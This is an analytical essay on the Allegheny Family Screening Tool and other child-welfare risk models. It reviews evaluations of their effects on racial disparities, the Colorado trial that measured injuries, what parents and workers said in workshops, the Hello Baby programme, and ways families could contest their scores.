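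The useful comparison is between screening with the tool and screening without it. Nobody can observe the same referral both ways, so researchers need a comparison group. The cleanest way to create one is to randomly choose which families' scores staff can see. Allegheny County decided against this, mainly for practical reasons, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Studies of the county have therefore had to compare hotline screening before and after the tool was introduced.

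### Investigations before and after August 2016

Rittenhouse and colleagues published the fullest comparison in July 2026. It covers 79,725 GPS referrals, the mostly neglect-related kind that screeners may close without an investigation, from January 2010 to September 2019. Every family reported after August 2016 was subject to the tool, so the study cannot say what it did to families overall. It asks whether the tool affected Black and White families differently:

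(Black rate after − Black rate before) − (White rate after − White rate before)

The rates below follow from the paper's averages and its simplest regression.

| Referrals screened in | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | about 51% | about 47% | −4.0 |
| White | about 40% | about 39% | −0.7 |
| Gap | 10.9 points | 7.6 points | −3.3 |

The gap shrank by 31%. Among referrals with similar allegations, callers, children and risk scores, it shrank by almost half, down 3.1 points from 6.4.

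Writing about an earlier evaluation, NCCPR (2019) argued that a county misses the point if it narrows racial gaps by drawing in more White children instead of fewer Black ones. But for investigations overall, the gap narrowed entirely because the rate for Black families fell. The rate for White families also fell slightly.

The results differed at the top of the scale. Among referrals scoring 18 to 20, the range that usually triggers the high-risk protocol, investigations became more common and the racial gap fell from 9.2 points to 3.2. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute this to the protocol's default. Before the tool was introduced, screeners closed high-scoring referrals more often when the family was White.

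The year-by-year results support this explanation but cast some doubt on the headline figure of 3.3 points. The overall gap dropped sharply in 2016 and then partly rebounded, so that figure is an average over three years in which the effect was weakening. The reduction lasted among high-scoring referrals, so the rebound must have come mostly from the low and middle scores, where staff usually had no default to follow. In the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, access to scores at first reduced investigations of low-risk families, but that effect also faded.

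A before-and-after study also has to assume that nothing else changed the racial gap at the same time. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, the launch did not coincide with other changes to screening. The county's own summary lists several:

- The county lowered the age for mandatory home visits before the screening decision from under 7 to under 4.
- It began requiring such visits for home-schooled children, and for families with four or more referrals in two years and no investigation.
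- Screeners began recommending a decision, where previously they had mostly gathered information for the supervisor.

The first change probably worked against the study's finding, if it had any effect. Screeners had leaned towards closing referrals about Black children in the age group that got visits, so ending visits for children aged 4 to 6 might have widened the gap. It is harder to tell which way the third change pushed the gap. But none of these rules depended on the score, and nothing on the county's list easily explains why the change in the gap was concentrated at scores of 18 and above.

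### Removals, with abuse referrals as a comparison

For removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues could add a comparison group. The county must investigate every abuse (CPS) referral whatever its score, so the tool cannot have changed which of those families the county investigated. If some other reform or trend were narrowing the racial gap in removals, the gap should narrow among abuse referrals too.

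The study counts a removal if any child on the referral enters foster care within three months. Before the tool was introduced, the gap in removal rates between Black and White families was 3.5 percentage points among GPS referrals. That gap then fell by about 1.8 points, while the gap among abuse referrals fell by 0.1. The difference between those two changes, 1.7 points or 48% of the original GPS gap, is the difference-in-differences estimate of the tool's effect.

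The estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Its 95% confidence interval ranges from a reduction of about 3.5 points to a very slight increase. The interval is this wide partly because the state had erased abuse records from before 2015, which left only 19 months of data from before the launch for comparison. The simpler before-and-after design, which uses GPS referrals back to 2010, gives a similar but much more precise estimate, a reduction of 1.9 points, but it doesn't account for other trends.

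Investigators never see the score, so the tool could have narrowed the gap in removals only by changing which families they investigated. As with investigations, the effect is concentrated among high-scoring referrals. The gap there narrowed in 2016 and stayed narrower. In the raw figures from 2015 onwards, removals fell by 1.4 points for Black families and rose by about half a point for White families, so NCCPR's objection is a little stronger for removals.

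### Comparing children with the same potential for maltreatment

A narrower gap is an improvement only if the old gap was unjustified. Adjusting for poverty, allegations or past referrals does not settle whether it was, because the records leave out dangers that a screener may have heard about, and some adjustments can hide discrimination. For example, if an agency scrutinises poor families too closely and Black families are more likely to be poor, comparing only equally poor families hides part of the unfairness.

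Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, instead compare children with the same potential for future maltreatment at home. Their usual proxy for that potential is whether the agency would investigate again within six months if the child stayed with the family. They define the unwarranted disparity as

Δ = (1 − *μ*) × Δ₀ + *μ* × Δ₁

Δ₁ is the racial gap in decisions about children who would suffer maltreatment if left at home, Δ₀ is the gap for children who would not, and *μ* is the share of all children who would. These quantities are difficult to measure because nobody sees what would have happened at home to a child in foster care.

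In Michigan, chance largely determines which screener takes a call. Some screeners' calls almost never end in foster care, so nearly all of the children stay at home, and their outcomes are a good guide to how the children in other screeners' calls would have fared at home. Baron and colleagues extrapolate towards such a screener to estimate the missing outcomes for children placed in foster care.

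Allegheny's screeners do not appear to get their calls at random, so Rittenhouse and colleagues could only estimate limits on the disparity. *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) explains how such limits work. Suppose an agency investigates 1,000 Black children, removes 100 of them, and reinvestigates 135 of the other 900 within six months.

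1. At the low end, assume the removed children would have fared like those who stayed, 15% of whom had another investigation. Then 150 of the 1,000 had the potential for maltreatment, and the agency removed 15 of them, or 10%.
2. At the high end, assume that every removed child would have suffered maltreatment. Then 235 had the potential, and the agency removed 100 of them, or 43%.
3. Repeat this for White children. If the agency removed 50 of 1,000 and investigated 95 of the other 950 again, it removed between 5% and 34% of those with the potential.
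4. Do the same for children without the potential, and combine the results with the formula.

With equal numbers of Black and White children, the unwarranted disparity is between roughly 1.5 and 5 points, compared with a raw gap of 5 points. In practice, this range is often narrower, because agencies nationally remove only 6.2% of the children they investigate.

With foster care within six months as the proxy, the unwarranted disparity in Allegheny's screening decisions was 8.8 to 10.4 points before the tool and 6.2 to 7.2 points afterwards, a reduction of roughly 30%. The reductions were again largest among high-scoring referrals.

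The estimated disparity depends a good deal on the proxy. Baron and colleagues point out that if people report Black families more readily, Black children left at home will have more repeat investigations and so look more at risk than they are. The method would then understate the unwarranted disparity. Using foster care as the proxy avoids some of that problem but brings in any bias in removals.

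The Michigan results also suggest that a smaller gap isn't always good for Black children. Among children with the potential for maltreatment, 8% of calls about Black children ended in foster care, compared with 4% of calls about White children. Among children without that potential, the gap was small and not statistically significant. Baron and colleagues suggest that the system may be leaving White children in dangerous homes. Their national study found that unwarranted disparity declined between 2008 and 2020, mainly because agencies removed fewer Black children who had the potential for maltreatment, which may have made those children less safe. On that view, investigating more high-risk White families could be a gain if the intervention helps them, contrary to what NCCPR argues.

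### Missed removals and needless investigations

To find out whether decisions improved for each group, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted two kinds of mistake. A missed removal is a case where screeners closed a referral and the child was removed from home within six months. A needless investigation is one that was not followed by a removal in that time or, under a second definition, one in which the investigator substantiated nothing.

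| Share of all GPS referrals | Black, before | Black, after | White, before | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed removals | 3.02% | 2.70% | 1.50% | 1.17% |
| Investigations with no removal | 42.8% | 41.2% | 37.0% | 35.6% |
| Investigations with nothing substantiated | 24.8% | 20.2% | 21.7% | 17.8% |

After the tool was introduced, screeners missed about three fewer removals per 1,000 referrals for both Black and White families. Because White families started from a lower rate, the same reduction was a 22% drop for them, compared with 11% for Black families. Missed removals went from 2.0 to 2.3 times as common among Black referrals as among White ones, while the difference between the two rates stayed at 1.5 percentage points.

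The evidence for both the improvement for Black children and the rise in the ratio is fairly weak. The paper's *p*-value of 0.047 for Black children comes from a test for a decrease only. A test for change in either direction would give about 0.09. The ratio is calculated from only a few hundred missed removals in each group and period, so chance could explain the rise.

Rittenhouse and colleagues call these shares false negative and false positive rates, but they divide by all referrals. The usual rates divide by the referrals with a removal and without one, respectively. Combining the table with the screening rates given earlier yields rough estimates of both:

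| Usual error rate | Black, before | Black, after | White, before | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 28% | 33% | 35% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 48% | 45% | 39% | 37% |

On the usual measure, after the tool was introduced, the share of removals that screeners missed rose among Black families and fell among White families. The group that fared worse on this measure changed from White families to Black families.

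Missed removals made up a larger share of all removals of Black children after the tool was introduced because removals became less common, mostly among families the county had investigated. Before the tool, about 11% of Black referrals led to a removal within six months, compared with about 8% afterwards. This change is harmless if investigators had been removing Black children who could safely have stayed at home. If the tool had instead led screeners to close referrals about Black children in danger, missed removals should have risen as a share of all referrals, but they fell. That is fairly good evidence against the second explanation, though it doesn't account for children in danger whom nobody reported again.

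The effects also differ by score. Among high-scoring referrals, missed removals fell in both groups while investigations with no removal rose. Among lower-scoring referrals, missed removals hardly changed and investigations with no removal fell. Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that families of both races were probably better off, because missing a case of severe maltreatment is very harmful and high-risk families may get useful services from an investigation. This conclusion depends on a judgement about how much the extra investigations of high-scoring referrals burden families.

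They also checked the abuse referrals, where the share of investigations with no removal rose over the same period. They take this as a sign that the improvement elsewhere was not part of a general trend. But the share of abuse investigations with nothing substantiated rose by 9 points for White families and 11 for Black families, a large change for a group the tool did not affect. Either the cases or the investigators' standards were changing, so the substantiation figures are an unreliable measure of the tool's effect on neglect referrals.

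### The independent evaluations

The county had already commissioned an evaluation from two Stanford researchers who had no part in building the tool. Their report, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), compared about 31,000 children referred between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. They left out the first four months of the tool's use because the software at first produced no score unless the county already had a record of a child on the referral. Rittenhouse and colleagues include those months in the period with the tool.

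The evaluators counted an investigation as accurate if it led to an open case, or to a new referral within 60 days. By this measure, accuracy rose after the tool was introduced, but some of the gain was later lost, faster for Black children than for White children. Decisions to close a referral may have become slightly less accurate, mostly for children aged 4 to 6, the group for whom the county had just ended mandatory home visits.

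Their result on investigations differs from the later study's because the two use different baselines. Before the tool, the share of children screened in had been falling, and falling faster for Black children. The tool and its accompanying policies halted the decline, with a larger effect for Black children. If the decline would otherwise have continued, the tool led to more investigations of Black families. Rittenhouse and colleagues compare the later years with the average since 2010 and find fewer investigations of Black families.

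The racial gap was unusually small in the quarter before the launch, and the tool seems to have had no effect when measured against that quarter alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that the longer record shows no consistent trend, which is a reasonable argument for using its average as the baseline. A trend over 19 months is also a weak basis for predicting the next three years. Still, the result deserves less confidence than its small standard error suggests, because it depends so much on the choice of baseline.

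Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation on Allegheny Family Screening Tool Released* (2019), a press release, credited the tool and the accompanying policies with better accuracy and smaller racial disparities. The evaluators themselves, quoted in the county's summary, concluded that there were "no large or consistent differences" across racial or age groups. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the racial disparity in how often investigators opened a case narrowed partly because they opened more cases for White children, a result NCCPR objected to.

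The evaluation did not find that screeners' decisions became more consistent, which was one of the county's main goals in adopting the tool. Differences in decisions among the 11 screeners who handled many referrals in both periods did not change significantly, though the sample was too small to detect anything but a large change. The county's explanations were that screeners had gained more say in decisions at the same time and that staff often disagreed with the tool, screening in only 61% of the referrals it marked as mandatory.

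Rittenhouse and colleagues found a more positive result using a different measure. For each of 29 screeners, they calculated the gap between the screener's screen-in rates for Black and White referrals. These gaps varied much less after the launch, and the screeners with the most extreme gaps moved towards the rest. Some of this could be noise, because a screener needed only 20 referrals in each period to be included. With 10 Black and 10 White referrals, chance alone would typically move the gap by around 22 percentage points. If screeners had fewer referrals before the launch, their gaps would have varied more in that period even if their habits never changed.

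A second evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), compared the same early period with October 2019 to March 2021, when screeners were using a revised model. Investigations rose by about 2 points, almost entirely among families under the high-risk protocol. Removals within 180 days of an investigation fell by 2.7 points for GPS referrals and by 1.5 points for abuse referrals, so more than half of the fall for GPS referrals may have had nothing to do with the tool.

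Racial differences in the immediate decisions generally narrowed. Over 180 days, some narrowed and others widened. The evaluators warn that they cannot fully separate the tool's effects from those of the policies introduced with it, or say what would have happened without COVID-19.

### A trial that measured injuries

Removals, case openings and repeat referrals all depend on the agency or on the people who call it. The Colorado trial in *Better Together?* is valuable because it used hospital records instead. The economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills randomised the families of 4,681 children reported to one large county between November 2020 and March 2022. The team deciding whether to investigate could look up a score from 1 to 20 for some families but not for the others. Families reported again stayed in their original group.

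The main outcome was an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, such as injuries, exposure to drugs, and emergencies that ordinary care could have prevented. The index counted visits starting 30 days after the referral, to avoid counting check-ups arranged by an investigator as harm. In the February 2026 version of the paper, access to the score reduced the index by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). All six components fell, but none of them significantly at the 5% level.

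Injury admissions fell by 21%, or about 34 for every 1,000 children (*p* = 0.068), with a margin of error from 71 fewer to 3 more. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by 60%, but Grimon and Mills had not planned this test when they registered the trial. They had registered the index's six components but not the way of combining them. Other ways of combining them gave similar results, although the result for a simple count of visits was only borderline significant.

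Grimon and Mills estimate that the score reduced differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income by 50% to 80%, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result, which they attribute in a footnote to an error in how their software handled the test.

Without the score, Black children in the trial with below-median risk were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children at similar risk. With the score, the two rates were similar. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is almost impossible to estimate from so few children.

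The score did not increase the number of investigations or shift them towards high-scoring families. Teams seem to have chosen differently among families with similar scores. Their notes suggest that they spent more of the discussion on family structure and recent changes, perhaps because the score had already summarised the history. These results are encouraging for a tool that only informs, but they are little evidence about Allegheny's high-risk protocol, which the Colorado county did not have and which seems to account for most of Allegheny's narrower gaps. No published trial has tested how such a default affects injuries.

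The trials also differ in some of their results. In Colorado, repeat referrals fell by only 5%, which could easily be due to chance, and the trial was too small to support firm conclusions about removals. In the Northampton County trial, Baron and colleagues found fewer repeat referrals, and the children at highest risk received more services and more placements. The two agencies used their scores at different stages, so they may have improved different decisions.

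### Who did the measuring

Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, who wrote the 2026 Allegheny study with a third researcher, built the tool and disclose interests in a data consulting company. The choice of baseline, the definition of a mistake and the length of follow-up all affect the result, and people with a stake in the tool made those choices. That doesn't make the results wrong, and the paper reports several findings that weaken its own case, including the rebound. But other researchers can ask the county for the data, and a reanalysis by a team with no connection to the tool would be more useful than another favourable paper from its developers.

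The Colorado trial is only partly independent. Its authors did not build the tool, but the developers' research centre supplied the scores and the random assignments, and the trial is part of a research programme led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein.

In Allegheny, removal is the proxy for harm at nearly every step, so comparisons over time depend on investigators' error rate having stayed the same. But removals after Black referrals fell by about a quarter between the two periods. If they fell partly because investigators became more careful, the measure of harm changed, and a "missed removal" in 2018 did not mean quite the same thing as one in 2012.

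Hospital records are a better measure of injury, but they miss most of what people report to the hotline, such as hunger, truancy or a home without heat. None of these studies collected accounts from parents or children of what happened to them. In the Allegheny figures, a visit that ended with free child care and one that left a child afraid of another visit both count as an investigation with no removal.

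## Checking the tool against what families say they need

Three research teams have asked parents and child-welfare workers about risk models. One concluded that agencies should communicate better, and another that agencies should stop using the models. The teams asked different people different questions, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

### What people said when asked

Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, held workshops with 83 people, including families involved with child welfare, agency employees and service providers. They concluded that general distrust of the existing system contributed significantly to people's low comfort with algorithmic decisions, and they suggested greater transparency and better communication. Two of the five researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the Allegheny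 tool. According to the project's web page, *Community Perspectives on the Use of Algorithms by Government* (Centre for Social Data Analytics), the aim was to explore whether community views could inform guidelines for "trusted use" of algorithms.

That aim assumes that agencies will use algorithms. According to Stapleton and colleagues, Brown's team helped an agency develop a model and asked about scenarios tied to particular design choices, but not whether the agency should have a model at all. Cheng and colleagues cite Brown's study as finding that families and workers saw considerable benefit in certain proposed uses, though they worried about bias and wanted people to stay involved in decisions. Better communication makes sense if people misunderstand a tool, but it won't do much for parents who distrust an agency because of how it treated them.

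In a 2021 study, Cheng and colleagues asked what would make a model's predictions fair. Eight of their 12 participants were social work students, five of whom had experience as social workers. The other four were parents, recruited through the researchers' social media and parent groups rather than through child-welfare agencies. None of the four gave their race as Black. Each participant spent about 90 minutes examining synthetic cases based on Allegheny County's data.

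The participants compared 14 pairs of cases and said which, if either, the tool should prioritise. They were unanimous on only one pair, where they chose the case with the more serious allegation. The Allegheny score leaves out the current allegation, so it could not reflect that preference.

In the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, eight of the 12 participants supported equal error rates when asked about race, six supported equal flag rates, and six wanted the model to ignore race. A lead of two people in such a small sample is a poor reason to choose a measure. Participants also interpreted the questions differently. Some liked equal flag rates as a goal but objected to forcing the tool to meet it. Others supported equal error rates but did not want to reduce accuracy for any group to get them, although the usual corrections often do that.

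Stapleton and colleagues asked whether agencies should use these models at all. They worked independently of any agency and held seven online workshops with 35 people. Fourteen were parents with personal experience of the system, and 20 had worked for a child-welfare agency or studied child social work, with some overlap. Most participants were Black or Latina women in New York or California. The researchers recruited 13 of the participants through a contact at one organisation for affected parents, which also trains parent advocates.

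Of the 32 people who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. Twenty-six did not trust agencies to make unbiased decisions, and only one did. The workshops did not significantly change people's answers, so their opposition to the models does not seem to have come from the discussions.

Parents' objections often came from their own experience. One described workers stripping a child naked and searching the home. Another had called a domestic violence hotline for help and said the agency then investigated her and removed her child. Workers were often critical too. One participant, a former foster youth who ran a private agency, argued that six open cases show that the system failed to help six times and show nothing about the family. The Allegheny tool treats such a history as information about the family's risk.

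Participants wanted agencies to give families money, housing, child care and medical services, and to give parents more say in policy. They also wanted researchers to use the data to evaluate agencies, foster homes and the people who make reports. Two participants suggested a tool to show teachers and other mandated reporters, who must by law report suspected maltreatment, when not to report and where else to send a family.

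Participants' views on neighbourhood data depended on how it would be used. Ten opposed using zip codes or demographic details to score families. Another suggested finding the three zip codes with the most child-welfare involvement and persuading large companies to create living-wage jobs there.

Stapleton and colleagues concluded that agencies should not use predictive risk models at all. Most participants opposed the current models, but the conclusion is stronger than some of their views. A few thought a model could help with daily decisions while larger reforms took shape, and many suggested rules for agencies that kept using one.

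### Why the answers differ

The researchers' loyalties cannot fully explain the differences, because Chouldechova, who has also worked with the Allegheny tool's developers, is an author of all three studies. The wording of the questions seems more important. A parent who wanted the agency to leave families alone could say so directly in Stapleton's workshops. In Brown's workshops, the same view might have appeared as low comfort with a design, and Cheng's questions about fairness measures gave parents little chance to express it.

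How the parents were recruited probably mattered too. Parents who train as advocates after an investigation are likely to be more critical than parents who respond to a message on social media. Families who were glad of an agency's help may have less reason to join an advocacy group.

The workshops show what contact with an agency can do to a family, which the evaluations of the Allegheny tool did not measure. The workshops cannot show how common these experiences are. They also cannot show whether the Allegheny tool improved decisions, because most participants lived elsewhere and were responding to a short, general explanation of risk models. The finding that people distrust the system is better supported, because Brown's and Stapleton's teams both reached it despite their different relationships with agencies.

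Children are largely missing from this research. Stapleton's team excluded anyone under 18 and had only one former foster youth and one adoptee among its participants. The team acknowledges that former foster youth and adoptees may disagree with parents and workers. Cheng's team recruited only parents and social workers, and Brown's team describes families as a single group, without separating children's views from their parents'. Saxena and Guha, who studied caseworkers, call for research with foster children, parents and foster parents.

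None of the three teams separately lists families who were scored but not investigated, and many of these families may not know they were scored. The teams also don't separately list adults whom an agency failed to protect as children. These adults might care more about missed cases than about needless investigations.

### Stated needs and fairness measures

The usual fairness measures don't cover most of what people asked for, just as they don't cover the sibling ties that New York's rules protect. These measures compare a tool's flags with later records, but most of these needs depend on what happens after the flag.

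| Stated need | Would a fairness measure show that the county is meeting it? | What the county could check |
|---|---|---|
| Money | No | How many families receive cash, how much and how soon |
| Housing | No | How many families have a safe, affordable home a year later |
| Treatment | No | Waiting times, and whether parents get the treatment they want |
| Being heard | No | Whether parents and children say staff listened, and what changed as a result |
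| Fewer investigations | Partly: false positive rates and flag rates matter, but equal rates can both be high | Actual investigations per 1,000 children in each group |
| Protection for children in danger | Partly: the false negative rate counts missed removals, not all missed harm | Injuries, deaths and children's own accounts |

Equal performance across groups can hide a tool's failure on the last two needs. For example, a tool that missed 80% of the children in danger in each group would have equal false negative rates.

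Publicly funded treatment is a particularly awkward case because a record of it could raise a family's score in the version of the Allegheny tool that the ACLU audited.

Effective help can make a tool look worse. Suppose a tool flags 300 of 1,000 children, and 120 of them would enter foster care without help. Another 80 children enter care without being flagged. The county then gives the flagged families rent money and child care, which prevents 60 of the 120 removals.

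| Measure | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged children removed | 120 of 300 (40%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| False positive rate | 180 of 800 (22.5%) | 240 of 860 (27.9%) |
| False negative rate | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 of 140 (57.1%) |

The tool flagged the same children, and 60 more of them are living at home, but it looks less accurate on all three measures. If another group got no help and its figures stayed the same, the tool would also lose predictive parity between the groups. To avoid counting successful help as the tool's error, the county would need to estimate what would have happened without the help, as Coston and colleagues did for investigations.

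The measures also leave out what a model costs. Participants in Stapleton's workshops wanted money to go to families instead, and the researchers note that Allegheny's developers received more than $1 million. Children's Rights' *Data and Automation in the Family Policing System* similarly objects to federal support for predictive tools while the government cuts supportive funding. $1 million would pay for about 1,400 emergency grants of $700, which would matter to those families but would not replace continuing income or housing support.

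### Hello Baby and the meaning of need

Some of Stapleton's participants thought models could help direct resources to families. Allegheny County DHS's *Hello Baby* describes a voluntary programme of the same name that does this for families with newborns. It offers something to every family and more intensive support to those whom a model puts in a higher tier. The county began a pilot in 2020 and expanded the intensive tiers countywide in February 2022.

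The rules on consent differ between scoring and services:

1. Hospital staff tell mothers that the county will use its records to decide which services to offer, and give them a postcard for opting out. In its reply to two ethics reviewers, Allegheny County DHS (2020) said it would also mail families a second explanation.
2. About six weeks after the birth, the county runs the model for families that have not opted out.
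3. Outreach workers receive names and contact details, but not the records behind the score, according to a staff script from Allegheny County DHS (2020).
4. Families decide whether to enrol, and can leave at any time.

Services therefore require a parent's agreement, but scoring requires only that the parent has not objected. Putnam-Hornstein told TalkPoverty (2019) that the process was "truly voluntary from start to finish". That fairly describes the services, but not the scoring, because a parent who misses the notices is still scored. Lysy's *Hello Baby*, a retelling of federal evaluation reports, says that overwhelmed hospital staff may not have given the materials to every family during the pandemic.

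Vaithianathan and colleagues developed the model from the records of 52,520 children born between 2012 and 2015. It predicts whether a child will enter foster care because of maltreatment before turning three. The developers left out physical and behavioural health records because the county has them only for people who use publicly funded services. This avoids one source of unfairness found in the hotline tool. But they still considered child-protection, homelessness and criminal justice records, which cover poor families more heavily.

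In a test on 13,155 births, 19.9% of the children in the top 5% of scores entered foster care by age three, so about four in five did not. This group made up about 54% of all the children removed, so almost half of the removals involved children outside it. (The paper calls the first figure recall and the second precision, which reverses the usual meanings.)

Children who scored in the top 5% were also 5.5 times as likely as the rest to die or nearly die in an event linked to violence, an accident or maltreatment. The published rates imply about 8 such events per 1,000 high-scoring children, compared with 1.4 per 1,000 others, so more than 99% of high-scoring children had no such event.

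Vaithianathan and colleagues compared the model with two simpler ways to choose a similar number of families. Selecting teenage mothers and randomly selecting families on Medicaid each produced a group with about three times the risk of death or near-death. Erin Dalton, the county's human services director, argues in an update from Allegheny County DHS (2023) that such simple rules select too many families with low needs. The comparison supports using a model when places are scarce, but a random draw from everyone on Medicaid is a weak alternative to test it against. A programme could combine several simple criteria, or ask parents what they need.

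The county largely uses "need" to mean risk. In the script, staff tell parents that the model estimates their chance of future involvement with child welfare, then say that the programme aims to reach families with the greatest need. A couple who cannot pay the rent but have no record with the county might get a low score. They can still approach a family centre themselves, but they may miss the outreach that higher-scoring families receive.

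The help is close to what Stapleton's participants requested. According to Lysy, partners have offered temporary help with rent and child care, one-time grants of up to $2,500, and prepared meals twice a week for six weeks. Families in crisis can get a separate $700 emergency payment through the department's service providers. Some staff and community members worried that this kind of help would encourage dependency, but the county expanded it.

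The county's record on listening to families is mixed. From 2017, it asked families and service providers whether they were comfortable with its plans for using data, a question much like the one in Brown's workshops. Allegheny County DHS's *Community Engagement* (2020) says the county incorporated all their input. After hearing from the community and reviewing its data, the county opened its most intensive tier to families scoring 19 as well as those scoring 20. But it did not launch a council for parents to help shape the programme until August 2023, about three years after the pilot began.

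Allegheny County (2024) describes an evaluation of Hello Baby's effects that compares children born before and after the programme began. It includes eligible families who never enrolled, which avoids attributing to the programme any differences between parents who accept help and those who refuse it. The outcomes measured, substantiated maltreatment and foster care, matter to children, but they do not show whether a family's housing improved or whether a parent found the visits useful. Home visits could also reveal more maltreatment, so a rise in substantiated cases would not necessarily mean that more children were being harmed.

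### Matching services by predicted benefit

The families at greatest risk are not always those who would gain most from a service. Suppose a county has 100 places in a home-visiting programme and two groups of 100 families who could use them. Visits would reduce the chance of removal from 20% to 18% in the first group and from 8% to 2% in the second. Ranking families by risk would give all the places to the first group and prevent two removals, whereas giving them to the second group would prevent six.

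A plan to choose services by predicted benefit appeared in December 2025. Green, Glass and colleagues, in *Aligning a Household-Level Service Array Through a Jurisdiction-Wide Child Maltreatment Prevention Effort*, propose a three-stage study. (The lead author is Jamaal Green, not the Green who wrote about substantive fairness. The team includes Purdy and Glass, who developed Oregon's fairness correction.)

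1. A model uses past maltreatment cases, violent crime and features of the built environment to map neighbourhoods where children are at higher risk.
2. The local government offers more services in those areas, such as prenatal care, subsidised day care and parenting support. Families can choose whether to take part.
3. After perhaps three years of services and two more years of follow-up, another model looks for the combination of services that best improves the predicted outcome for each household, within limits such as cost and availability.

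The first stage identifies places rather than scoring individual parents, which avoids one of the objections to Hello Baby. But it relies on past maltreatment findings and crime data, so heavy policing or reporting could make an area look more dangerous. The main outcome is again maltreatment as agencies record it. A parent who asks for rent money might be offered counselling instead because the model predicts a better result on that measure.

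The third stage also relies on associations between services and outcomes, which may not reflect what the services caused. Suppose caseworkers send the families in the worst trouble to drug treatment. Of 100 treated families, 30 have a later maltreatment finding, compared with 10 of 100 untreated families whose records look similar. A model could estimate that treatment makes things worse, even if 45 of the treated families would have had a finding without it.

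Green and colleagues distinguish their method from causal modelling and say it could also take fairness into account. To learn which services help, an agency could choose randomly among eligible families when it has too few places. It could also ask families to rank the services they want and check whether getting their first choice leads to better results. In September 2025 the team was still recruiting a jurisdiction for the study.

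### When the source of help can also investigate

Many parents may refuse even useful help if they think it could lead to an investigation. A parent in Stapleton's workshops said that stigma makes communities "hide in their struggles" instead of asking for support. The mother who called a domestic violence hotline and then lost her child had a concrete reason for this fear. Home visitors may notice danger that nobody else sees, but they may also report poverty or an untidy home to the child-welfare agency.

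The county describes Hello Baby as "unaffiliated with child protective services", and community organisations do much of the direct work. But the human services department that leads the programme also runs the child-protection hotline. Child welfare refers some families to Hello Baby, and state child-welfare funds have helped pay for it. One partner organisation, quoted by Lysy, did not want families to see it as part of the county or as child welfare.

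Outreach can put pressure on families even when the services are voluntary. Another partner told evaluators that staff struggled to decide how long to keep contacting people who seemed uninterested, because they had to show funders that they had made every effort. A parent who fears the agency may find it harder to refuse with each call.

A county could reduce this fear by barring hotline staff from seeing Hello Baby scores or learning who refused an offer. It could also limit the number of contacts and publish how often visits lead to a maltreatment report. Some risk would remain, because workers who are mandated reporters would still have to report suspected abuse.

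The main reply to the surveillance objection is that children's needs can conflict with their parents' wishes. According to the county, nearly 80% of the Allegheny children who died from abuse or neglect between 2009 and 2016 were under three. Lysy reports that in half of the cases where a child died or was seriously injured, nobody had previously referred the family to child welfare. A baby cannot ask for help, and a parent who is hurting a child has a reason to keep visitors away. Research that draws mostly on the views of parents and workers may give too little weight to this danger.

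The reply is strongest when there is evidence that a child is unsafe. It is weaker when a family needs food, rent or child care, because the same help will usually benefit both parent and child. Refusing a visit is also weak evidence of danger, since parents may refuse because an agency has mistreated them before.

Hello Baby lets parents decline however high their score. This protects their choice, but the programme may not reach a child whose parent is hiding abuse. If the county treated refusal as grounds for an investigation, it might find some of those children, but the offer would no longer be voluntary and more parents might avoid asking for help.

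## Giving families notice and a way to challenge the score

Parents reported to the hotline may never learn that software scored their family, while those who turn down Hello Baby at least know that the county made an offer. Giving families reasons and hearing their side is difficult at the hotline, because screeners use the score before the family knows about the call.

### What a family would need

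Suppose the county's software attaches a stranger's jail record to a father, and the household's score rises from 16 to 18. The high-risk protocol now applies, and an investigator visits. To fix this, the parents need to know that a score exists, see the records behind it, get the false record corrected, and get an answer from someone with authority over the case. If they know only that the score was 18, they can object that it seems high, but they can't identify the error.

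Matching errors occur. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services explained in 2019 that its software estimates which records belong to the same person and misses some duplicates, so a score can leave out records stored under a second identity number. The father's problem would be the reverse, a false match between two people. In an early survey, nearly three-quarters of call screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did, though these are impressions, not measured errors. The county has since given workers a way to report scores that surprise them, but its published materials don't describe one for parents.

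Parents given only a list of records would not know which ones mattered to the score. The tool's second version made this fairly easy to work out, because it multiplied each item by a weight and added up the results to get the logarithm of the odds of removal. If a jail record had a weight of 0.4, it would multiply the odds by *e*^0.4, or about 1.5. A child with a 20% risk without the record (odds of 0.25) would have odds of 0.37 with it, which is a risk of 27%. The county could rerun the model without the disputed record and tell the parents whether the protocol would still have applied. Sometimes it would, because the correction might lower one child's score from 19 to 15 but leave a sibling's at 19.

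Correcting errors doesn't help a family whose records are accurate but, in its view, irrelevant. A mother who was on juvenile probation at 15 cannot dispute that it happened. She would need a reviewer who can consider what she has done since and set the score aside.

Some of the records will be about other people. If an uncle's addiction treatment raised the score, showing the parents that record would breach his privacy. The county could instead tell the parents that a record about another adult contributed to the score, and let that adult check it. The parents still wouldn't have enough information to argue their case, but the check would at least catch a record matched to the wrong person.

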